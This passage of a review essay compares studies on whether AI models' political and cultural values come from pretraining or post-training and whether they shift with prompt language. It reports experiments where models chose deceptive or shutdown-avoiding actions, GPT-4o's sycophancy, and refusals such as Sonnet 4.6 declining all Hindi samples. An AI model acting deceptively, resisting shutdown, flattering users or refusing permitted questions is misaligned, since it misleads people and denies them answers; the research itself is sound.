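| Olmo 3 DPO data | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Political documents made up an average of 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data, but those in post-training were more one-sided. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model, because the correlation was 0.91 or more for the Olmo base model and only slightly higher after SFT.

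The correlations don't support such a specific conclusion. Each is based on only eight policies, and the four pretraining datasets have such similar stances (their average correlation with each other is 0.96) that a model that matches one will match them all. The post-training data also leans the same way on every policy, so the correlations cannot show whether the finished model got its stances from pretraining or post-training.

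Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, found a similar pattern for 32 issues before the US Supreme Court. The stances of two OLMo assistants correlated with their pretraining data at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with their post-training data. However, the stances of six of the eight models tested correlated with the OLMo pretraining data, although only the two OLMo models are known to have trained on it directly. Web text seems to have a tilt that many models share. That could help explain why assistants from different companies often sound politically alike, but it is poor evidence about why they differ. Ceron and colleagues call their own correlations "associative rather than causal".

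### Adding values during pretraining

The best reply to the objection about correlation is to change the pretraining data and keep everything after it the same. This is expensive, but two groups did it in 2026. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most discussions of AI removed. They trained two others on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

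In the test, models chose between two actions in scenarios about matters such as deception or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model with ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with extra bad examples 51% and the model with extra good examples 9%. All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. After this, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text.

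A difference from pretraining can survive a substantial amount of identical post-training, but it does not always. After post-training, the model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to a bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target.

Minder and colleagues measured values more directly. They had a language model write first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text. The researchers trained some 3-billion-parameter models on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some not at all. All the models then went through the same SFT, with example answers that also followed the constitution.

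The researchers inferred each model's priorities among 16 values from its choices in moral dilemmas. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others, including those trained on the same reflections late, ranked learning and creativity highest. For these models, constitution-based example answers alone did not produce the intended priorities, which is a serious problem for the view that SFT alone sets values.

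SFT still strongly affected whether the early values appeared. The early-trained model lost much more of its advantage on the dilemmas when Minder and colleagues used the original example answers from public datasets instead of the matched ones. In another test, they removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early-trained model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, so those citations must have come from pretraining, but the drop of almost four fifths shows how much SFT contributed.

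The two groups disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training, whereas Minder and colleagues found that late reflections didn't change value priorities. Their documents and tests differ too much to settle the matter. Scale may also matter, since the early-trained model was better than the late-trained one at avoiding risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment and about 19 in a larger one. Even the larger model is tiny by commercial standards, and neither group used reinforcement learning on the scale that companies now do.

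### Why base models are hard to question

Claims about a base model's values are hard to test because a base model continues text and may not answer a question at all. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that when they asked base models a yes-or-no question directly, usually neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most likely continuations. Liu and colleagues always ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first because it teaches a model to reply with an option number, which their scoring required.

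Post-training also changes how often a model takes a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. A drop in support for a policy after post-training could therefore reflect more opposition or more neutral answers.

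Haller and colleagues addressed this problem by showing the model a Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions and having it predict the next answer. They repeated this for up to 192 members of parliament. The bias on a question is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. With this method, base models answered in the right format, though not always sensibly. OLMo's base model predicted "no" all 1,222 times, which suggests a general tendency to predict "no" rather than a political judgement on each question.

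The researchers describe the effect of instruction tuning as relatively small in most cases, but some of the shifts they report for Llama 3.1 look large. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the bias moved by more than 15 percentage points on three of seven questions. On whether one parent should stay at home full-time, the model went from overestimating agreement by 21 points to underestimating it by 27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the bias moved by more than 15 points on five of the seven questions. The method measures how a model predicts other people's opinions, and these predictions may differ from the opinions it expresses when a user asks for its own.

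*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. It found separate patterns for five kinds of moral concern, including care and loyalty, already present after pretraining. Post-training strengthened or weakened these patterns but did not create them, which fits the view that it works with what pretraining has already produced. However, a model needs some representation of loyalty even to write a convincing traitor, so having the concept does not show that the model favours loyalty.

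A better way to handle this difficulty is to question only finished assistants. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues compared models after identical post-training, when all of them had learned to answer, so they could trace the remaining differences to pretraining. Their models still chose between fixed options. Minder and colleagues measured preferences by the probabilities the models gave those options, because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely.

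### How far later training can move a model

The other main objection is that fine-tuning can greatly change stances, as Bhatia and colleagues showed with WildChat and with strongly contrasting preference pairs. Later training can also weaken values that developers added earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with models that had acquired compassion for animals late in pretraining. On an English test of that compassion, models scored 32 percentage points lower after training for helpfulness than after training for coding. Helpfulness training is a standard part of post-training, so developers can weaken a value from pretraining without intending to.

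Defenders of the pretraining view can reply that a large shift in two models doesn't necessarily remove the difference between them. Suppose one base model gives neutral answers 20% of the time and another 40%. If the same SFT raises both by 30 points, each model has changed by more than the original 20-point gap, but the gap remains. Murthy and colleagues found roughly this pattern with feedback data. Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on chemistry texts, which weakened the intended values in all of them, but those values remained stronger in the early-trained models.

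This reply works for assistants with different base models but the same later training. Commercial assistants usually differ in both. Successive versions of an assistant may share a base model, and then pretraining cannot explain why they differ. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to a model already in use, and OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to later training. Pretraining can help explain the differences between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only to the extent that their pretraining differed.

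## Whether one model expresses the same values in every language

An assistant uses the same parameters whatever language its user writes in. If Sonnet 4.6 gives warmer feedback on the bakery plan in Hindi than in Russian, both answers come from the same pretraining, example answers and rewards, so differences in training between models can't explain the gap. If the gap is real, something about the prompt's language must cause it.

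Labat, Ollion and Yvon set out two hypotheses about multilingual models in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*. A model may be a polyglot, like a person who has learned eight languages and keeps the same opinions in all of them. Or it may be a multitude, which answers like a collection of monolingual models that share one set of parameters but each have their own values. In that case, users in Prague and Paris who write to the same product in their own languages would get answers that reflect different values.

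A model can also express neither one set of values across languages nor a distinct set in each. If it changes its answer whenever someone reorders the options, its French and Czech answers will differ, but so will two of its French answers. Asking once in each language can't distinguish a model whose values depend on the language from one that has no stable answer.

### A survey in eight languages

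To separate the two, Labat and colleagues used questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already translated into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Most earlier work on the subject used machine translation. The team chose 24 questions with five-point scales, most running from strong agreement to strong disagreement with a neutral midpoint. The questions covered work, family, the environment, equality, and concern for groups such as neighbours, immigrants and the elderly.

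For each question, they also varied three things that should make no difference: the order of the five options (120 possible orders), whether letters or numbers label the options, and whether the prompt ends with a space, a new line or neither. That gives 720 prompts per question in each language and 5,760 across all languages. They took the option label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

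More than thirty open models answered variants of a first set of ten questions, and most answered inconsistently. A model that chooses at random among five options gives its most common answer about 20% of the time. Only seven models, all instruction-tuned, got above 40%, and only those seven went on to the other 14 questions. Even the most consistent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave its most common answer to just 59% of the variants of a typical question, or 77% if "agree" and "agree strongly" count as the same answer.

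### How much the language reveals about the answer

The main measure in the experiment is mutual information, which expresses how much one fact helps in guessing another. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in half of its 5,760 answers and disagrees in the other half. Guessing one of those answers is like guessing a coin toss, an uncertainty of one bit. If the model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, knowing the language settles the matter, and the language carries one bit of information. If the model agrees half the time in every language, knowing the language is no help and carries none. In general:

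information from language = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that remains once the language is known

With three possible answers (agree, neutral and disagree), the uncertainty can't exceed 1.58 bits. It would be zero for a perfect polyglot, which always gives the same answer. A perfect multitude's answers would vary overall, but knowing the language would remove all the uncertainty. The table shows averages over the 24 questions, in bits.

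| Model | Uncertainty about the answer | Information from language | Information from option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.187 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.276 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.15 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.05 | 0.238 | 0.258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.353 | 0.260 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.10 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.258 | 0.261 |

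Knowing the language of the prompt removes between 17% and 33% of the uncertainty, depending on the model. That is too much for a model that expresses the same values in every language, but far too little for one that expresses a separate set of values in each. The labels and the final character of the prompt have little effect, about 0.03 bits or less.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language carries more information about the answer than option order does. Their normalized measure supports this for all seven models, but in the raw figures above, order scores higher than language for four of them. They had good reason to normalize, because each of the 120 orders covers only 48 prompts, and chance differences between such small groups inflate the figure for order. But the normalized measure overcorrects. It divides by a quantity that grows with the number of possible orders or languages,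 so it would score language about twice as high as order even if both carried the same information.

A gentler correction subtracts the effect expected from chance alone, which by a standard approximation is up to 0.03 bits for option order and almost nothing for language. After this correction, language affects the answers at least as much as option order in all seven models. The conclusion still holds, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because the order of the options is meaningless and still affects the answers nearly as much as language does.

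In most of the base models, the order of the options mattered far more than language. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, order carried 0.93 bits on the first ten questions, compared with 0.015 for language. Such a model chooses largely by position, so neither hypothesis describes it.

### Where the languages agree and where they split

The averages hide large differences between questions. The next table counts the most common answer across all 56 combinations of the seven models and eight languages.

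| Statement | Information from language (bits) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| I would give up income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Same-sex couples are as good parents as others | 0.15 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 0.56 | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for a sick parent | 0.43 | 34 | 12 | 10 |
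| Work should come before spare time | 0.39 | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 8 | 18 | 30 |

Each model expresses similar views on gender equality and same-sex parents in every language, and the models agree with each other. Their views on work and family duty differ by language. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, usually agrees in three of the eight languages that children should care for a sick parent and usually disagrees in the other five. Relatives who ask it in different languages about caring for a sick father could therefore get advice based on opposite views.

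Answers about the environment are less consistent. In nearly every language, all seven models reject the idea that there are more important things in life than protecting the environment. But in six languages Mistral Nemo usually agrees that claims about environmental threats are exaggerated, and Llama 3.1 8B does so in five.

Labat and colleagues suggest that preference training is responsible for the agreement. Developers train assistants to avoid harm, including discrimination and damage to the environment, and no comparable rule covers whether work should come before leisure. The idea fits most of the table, but one question fits it badly. Asked whether employers should prefer their own nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce, Llama 3.1 70B usually agrees in seven of the eight languages, and Qwen 2.5 72B usually disagrees in seven. Harmlessness training ought to have produced more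 agreement on a question about treating immigrants unequally. (The question also names a different nationality in each language, so it isn't quite the same question throughout.)

All eight languages are European, which limits what the agreement on same-sex parents can show. Public opinion differs widely between Norway and Russia, but the experiment leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and so misses many of the cases where differences in the values a model expresses across languages would be easiest to see.

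### Signs of a multitude in newer models

An informal test in March 2026 examined some of the same questions in four newer models: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and how good for society they were, 20 times per topic, in four languages that included Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

Arabic moved the scores in broadly the same direction in all the models. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower than in the other languages, while religion, Islam and Christianity scored higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech barely moved, much as in the European survey.

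Sonnet 4.6 gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. No other combination of model and language did this. Users writing in Hindi plainly got different treatment, but a refusal isn't a low score and is hard to interpret as a value.

The two larger models varied somewhat more between languages than the two smaller ones, with an average standard deviation of 6 to 7 points against about 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results do not support the expectation that models will express more consistent values across languages as they improve.

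This test was small and covered few topics. A score out of 100 reduces a complicated judgement to one number, but it can show a shift, such as from 85 to 75, that an agree-or-disagree answer would not show.

### Signs of a polyglot

Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, expected models to express different values in different languages, but found that they mostly did not. She wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which covers some 90 countries. Some were survey items and others were requests for advice. She paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answered each question three times in each language, including English.

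The models answered most questions very similarly across languages, and their answers were more liberal and secular than those many speakers of those languages would give. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that men make better leaders than women or that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They also told a woman whose husband had hit her, in every language, that it was not her fault. ChatGPT gave the same advice in English, Chinese and Arabic to a parent who disapproved of a gay son, which was to listen, avoid judging and read more.

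The exceptions came mainly in open-ended questions. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT included good manners and hard work in its Chinese list, and tolerance and perseverance in its English one. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese, which Piper took as a warning against cultural explanations for what may be random variation. However, DeepSeek discouraged people from attending a protest when they asked in Chinese but not when they asked in English, a change ChatGPT didn't show.

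Three answers per language are enough to detect a reversal but not a change in frequency. If a model takes some position in 30% of its Hindi answers and never in English, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of three Hindi answers will include it. Many of the questions concerned gender, sexuality and violence, and Labat and colleagues' models also agreed across languages on the first two. A test about work and duty to parents might have produced a different result.

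Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the chat window, reasoned in English about a question in another language and then translated its conclusion. A model that works this way would express nearly the same values in every language, because it would reason about every question in the same one. Labat and colleagues' models answered with a single label, which left no room to reason in writing. That difference could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, but neither study measured how much by running one model with and without written reasoning in several languages.

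### What happens when users mention their country

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) kept the prompts in English and instead changed what Claude Sonnet 4 knew about the user. He chose 55 World Values Survey items on which countries disagree strongly. He put each to the model both as the survey question itself and as a request for advice that raised the same issue, such as a citizen of a corrupt democracy asking whether a military takeover is ever justified.

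On the direct questions, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of people in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. A single respondent who favours the ends of the scale will easily fall outside the range of national averages, because an average can reach 10 only if every person in the country picks 10.

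Pourdavood added a sentence to the requests for advice saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden and Nigeria. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the position implied by each reply on the survey's scale. A human coder checked 40 of these ratings and never differed by more than one point. Naming the country barely changed the positions. The average shift per country was about 0.11 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, and no country's shift was statistically significant.

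Claude's position changed in 138 of the 545 comparisons with available survey data, or about a quarter. It moved towards the views of people in the named country 83 times and away from them 55 times. The difference of 28 is about 5% of the 545 comparisons. Claude may be somewhat sensitive to where the user lives, but a user in Dhaka would be unlikely to notice it.

Pourdavood describes the result as a change of framing without a change of position. The evidence that the position stayed the same is strong, but the evidence that the framing changed is weaker, because the mix of styles was largely the same for every country. Style depended on the topic. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family, but in only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, where it usually presented several views and leaned towards one. It left the matter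 to the user's own culture or values in 3.5% of replies.

He also repeated the direct questions without their system prompt to see what it had contributed. The prompt had told Claude that it was completing a survey and should pick the option that best represented its view. Without it, refusals rose from 15% to 44% of responses. But on the 33 items that Claude answered both ways, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98 and differed by an average of 0.21 scale points. The largest change was on prostitution, from 5 to 7 out of 10. The system prompt apparently made Claude more willing to state a position without supplying the position. The comparison can't show whether this is also true of the 22 items that Claude refused every time without the prompt.

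Both results suggest that the model's positions remain stable when the surrounding text changes, as the polyglot hypothesis requires. This support is indirect, because telling Claude in English that a message comes from Egypt is a much smaller change than writing the message in Arabic, which replaces every word the model reads.

### Whether answers move towards the speakers' views

Whether a model's answers vary with the language is a separate question from whether they vary in the same direction as those of monolingual speakers. A model could give quite different answers in Hindi and German that are nothing like those of people in India or Germany. Labat and colleagues' experiment can't settle the second question, because it never compared the models' answers with those of the Europeans who took the survey.

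In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) examined both questions using the same data. They put 63 survey items to ten models in 11 languages and paired each language with one country, such as Hindi with India and Dutch with the Netherlands. The items came from the World Values Survey and from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism. Native speakers checked the translations. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

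Three kinds of prompt matter here. The first used the local language and asked for an answer from the perspective of a human. Without that phrase, models sometimes answered as machines; GPT-4, for instance, called leisure time unimportant because it doesn't need any. The second used the local language and also named a nationality. The third named the nationality but was in English.

The table shows two measurements from *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Spread is how much the answers vary between the 11 countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Match is the correlation between a model's 11 answers and the 11 national results, averaged over models and over questions or dimensions. A match of 1 would mean the model's answers rise and fall exactly as people's do.

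| Prompt | Spread, World Values Survey | Spread, Hofstede | Match, World Values Survey | Match, Hofstede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming a nationality did. On the World Values Survey items, the spread was not far below the 0.21 found among people. But the changes mostly didn't match the real differences between countries, so much of the language's effect seems to have little to do with what its speakers think. Naming a nationality in an English prompt tracked those differences better than prompting in the country's own language, and naming the nationality in that language also did worse than naming it in English.

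There are exceptions on religion and sexual morality. With the language as the only cue, the match was 0.62 for casual sex, 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.54 for sex before marriage. The newer GPT and Claude models shifted on similar topics in Arabic, so a prompt's language does seem to pull answers on these topics towards the views of its speakers. But the pull can be weak. National averages on homosexuality had a spread of 0.59, while the models' answers in the different languages had a spread of only 0.10. For some questions about science and politics, the match was negative.

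Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also correlated a model's answers to 23 questions with the average answers in each country. When the prompts were in Hindi, the models' answers correlated at 0.70 with those of Americans, 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.25 with those of Indians. When the prompts were in Arabic, the correlations were 0.69 with Americans, 0.69 with Germans and 0.26 with Egyptians. Prompts in a country's language raised the correlation with its people by 0.08 on average, compared with prompts in the other languages, and naming the nationality raised it by 0.16. Russian prompts lowered the correlation with Russians by 0.10. Under almost every kind of prompt, the models stayed closest to the same four countries: Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

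### One model in the languages of the world's surveys

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) covered far more countries with a single model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it how justifiable 13 acts are, from dodging a bus fare to euthanasia, in the languages that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study had used in each country. The model answered each question ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of questionnaires in each language, so Switzerland's score gives German answers a weight of about 70%, French 25% and Italian 5%.

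The answers differed substantially between languages, and languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. But the answers did not accurately reproduce the differences between countries. The model's scores matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries and worse elsewhere. They also placed Western and non-Western countries closer together than public opinion does, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

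Part of that convergence follows from the method. A country's score depends only on its languages, so Spain, with 95% of its score from Spanish, scores nearly the same as Mexico, whose score comes entirely from Spanish. Kenya's score is 86% from English, so it is close to Britain's. Actual opinion differs between Spain and Mexico and between Kenya and Britain, but no model could preserve those differences when language is its only cue. An assistant has the same limitation when a user writes in Spanish without saying where she lives.

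The convergence also depended on the subject. On cheating, bribery and similar offences, the model's answers condemned nearly everything in every language, more harshly than people do. On abortion, divorce and other personal matters, its scores clustered around the range typical of Western countries. People almost everywhere reject political violence, but the model's scores on it were more permissive than public opinion and varied more between countries. Vicario and colleagues suggest that these scores depend heavily on how the model interprets the phrase "political violence". If so, the variation between languages reflects different interpretations of the question more than different values.

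### Whether better language skills help

Perhaps the models were not fluent enough in some of the languages to pick up their speakers' views. If so, their answers should match those views better as models become more fluent. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using Google's Gemma models and a series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

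The researchers asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report what each one said, rather than to give its own opinion. Another model labelled the imagined replies as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in the real surveys. The prompts named no country, so in a Danish prompt the language was the only hint that the people were Danes.

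In the Gemma family, models with better language skills matched public opinion better. Among OpenAI's models this held in English, but in the other three languages the relationship was absent or negative. A model that is fluent in Danish therefore won't necessarily match Danish public opinion, even when it is asked to imagine a random sample of the public.

Self-consistency, the correlation between a model's results on the same topics when the prompts were reworded, was a better predictor of how well the model matched speakers. Repeated samples of real survey respondents correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84. The models scored lower, particularly outside English. This noise limits how closely a model's results can match anything else. If two rounds of the same questions correlate at only 0.25, neither round can be expected to correlate above about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with other data.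 Some of the poor match between models and speakers may therefore reflect unstable answers more than foreign values.

That explanation doesn't account for all the evidence. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, a model given the same prompt repeatedly gave its most common answer 87% of the time, and its Hindi profile still looked more American than Indian. But they didn't reword the prompts, so their figure can't rule out the kind of instability that Rystrøm and colleagues found.

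### What each side has to concede

Supporters of the polyglot hypothesis have to accept that language changes some answers by more than chance. The splits over work and family duty appeared across hundreds of variants of each prompt in each language, and the shifts in Arabic appeared in models from two companies. Much of the evidence for uniformity comes from questions about equality and discrimination, where developers have strong reasons to train for one answer everywhere. An assistant may not be as uniform on other questions, such as whether a daughter should give up her job to care for her mother.

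A model can also express the same position in a different manner from one language to another. Survey items record whether a model approves of something, and none of these experiments measured warmth or rigor. Claude could tell the bakery owner in both Hindi and Russian that her revenue forecast is too optimistic, but add far more praise in Hindi. It would then count as a polyglot in every test described here and still fit Anthropic's finding that Claude is warmest in Hindi.

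Supporters of the multitude hypothesis have to concede more, because their comparison with monolingual models goes further than the evidence supports. A model trained only on Hindi text by Hindi speakers should not resemble Americans more than Indians. Except on a few topics such as religion and sex, the answers in different languages look like variations on one profile, closest to the views of a few rich countries, rather than separate sets of local values. Switching to Hindi is therefore an unreliable way to get Indian views from an assistant, and naming the nationality doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the match with Indians rose from 0.25 to 0.33 when Hindi prompts also named the nationality, but was only 0.20 when English prompts named it.

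## Whether the measured differences are differences in values

Most of the reported differences between languages were measured with tests, and a test can create differences of its own. If an assistant agrees with a statement only when "agree" is the last option on the list, its answers reflect a preference for the last option. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answers are hard to interpret as values if they change drastically when only the form of a question changes. Sceptics apply the same argument to comparisons. If answers change with wording, format or setting, a gap between two models, or between answers in Hindi and Russian, may come from the test.

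The sceptics have to show more than instability. They have to show that the quirks behind it affect some models or languages more than others, because a quirk that moves two models equally cancels out in a comparison. There is good evidence that these quirks do have unequal effects.

### Option order and forced choice

*QSTN* (2025), which presents software for surveying models, reports that all nine models in earlier work favoured an option more when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last. Order affected larger models less. On a scale that ends with "strongly disagree", a small model could therefore seem to disagree with everything more than a large one does. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1.

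Averaging over many orders of the answer options stops position bias from pushing the score in one direction. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time before the researchers averaged over 32 versions of the prompt. But after averaging, a model that chooses mainly by position will score near the middle of the scale, which is easy to mistake for moderate views.

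Forcing models to choose an answer can also change how they rank against each other. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three small models on questions about gender stereotypes. Mistral 7B was the most biased when it had to pick an option and the least biased when it could answer freely.

### Translations that change the question

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared the English and official Spanish versions of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. Before looking at any answers, they flagged ten statements whose meaning differed between the versions. These ten make up 16% of the questionnaire and produced 17% of the total movement between the two languages on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, only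 slightly more than their share.

Translation can hide differences too. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same test items in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation but only 6.2 points lower with the model's. This is probably because models translate closely from the English, which makes the text easier for other models. These tests measured accuracy, but if values behave similarly, machine-translated questions will make a model look more consistent across languages than it is when people write their own prompts.

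### Answer length and the labelling model

A longer reply has more room for every value that a labelling model might mark. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models scored higher on a checklist as their answers got longer.

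Anthropic's labels for Claude's values have the same weakness, and Anthropic does not describe controlling for length. The effect of extra length partly cancels out because each axis measures the balance between two groups of values. But if longer replies tend to add more warnings than encouragement, some of Opus 4.7's measured caution may come from its tendency towards depth. It is debatable whether this is an artefact, since the user still reads the extra warnings.

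Correcting for length across languages is difficult. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) points out that Norwegian joins words that English writes separately, and that common tokenizers split Norwegian into more pieces. The same content can therefore have fewer words but more tokens in Norwegian than in English.

A labeller that is more accurate in some languages than in others is a more serious problem, because it can show a difference where none exists. Suppose half of an assistant's replies in Hindi and half of its replies in Russian are warm. The labeller recognizes 90% of the warm replies in Hindi but 70% in Russian, and in both languages it wrongly marks 10% of the other replies as warm. It will then label 50% of the Hindi replies and 40% of the Russian replies as warm.

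Leading models judge values more accurately in some languages than in others. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models judge whether answers in 14 languages expressed appropriate values, and compared their verdicts with those of native speakers. When the prompt contained only a definition, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time in Spanish and 57% in Chinese. The Chinese questions may have been harder, since each language had its own, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, did best in Chinese, at 81%. With a detailed checklist, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst languages fell from 26 points to 15. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller gap, at 12 points with the definition and 11 with the checklist.

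Few researchers check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used model judges in multilingual work or in low-resource languages, and found that many relied on a single judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and its instructions in each language. Anthropic's test with translated conversations was a partial check of this kind.

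### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss votes

Even a flawless questionnaire might not predict how a model would decide a real issue. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year and receive an official booklet on each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models both answer a questionnaire and vote on federal proposals.

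The questionnaire was Smartvote, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. It asks 75 policy questions, such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to answer yes or no to 48 proposals from the federal votes of March 2021 to March 2026. The main test used only the booklet's short summary. He left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main analysis because it refused to answer 98% of these questions in German.

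On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. The correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77 across the eight remaining models. On the votes, the average was +0.34, and agreement was usually highest with parties in the centre. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but with Die Mitte 22 points more on the votes. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took on the votes.

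Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a bill spells out what would change. Left-wing parties recommended "yes" more often, so a model that rejects most changes will seem to move away from them. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Changing from a four-point scale to yes or no lowers agreement overall, though Barmettler argues that it can't reverse the direction. The two tests also cover different policies, so a cleaner comparison would present the same policy once as a principle and once as a bill.

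He also repeated the votes in all four languages. The table shows how often a model voted yes in each language, and how often its answer was the same in all four.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
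| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Chance could explain more of the consistency for some models than for others. Grok says no so often that its answers would match in all four languages about 61% of the time even if its answers in one language were unrelated to those in another. GPT-5.4 says yes to about half of the proposals, so its answers would match by chance 13% of the time.

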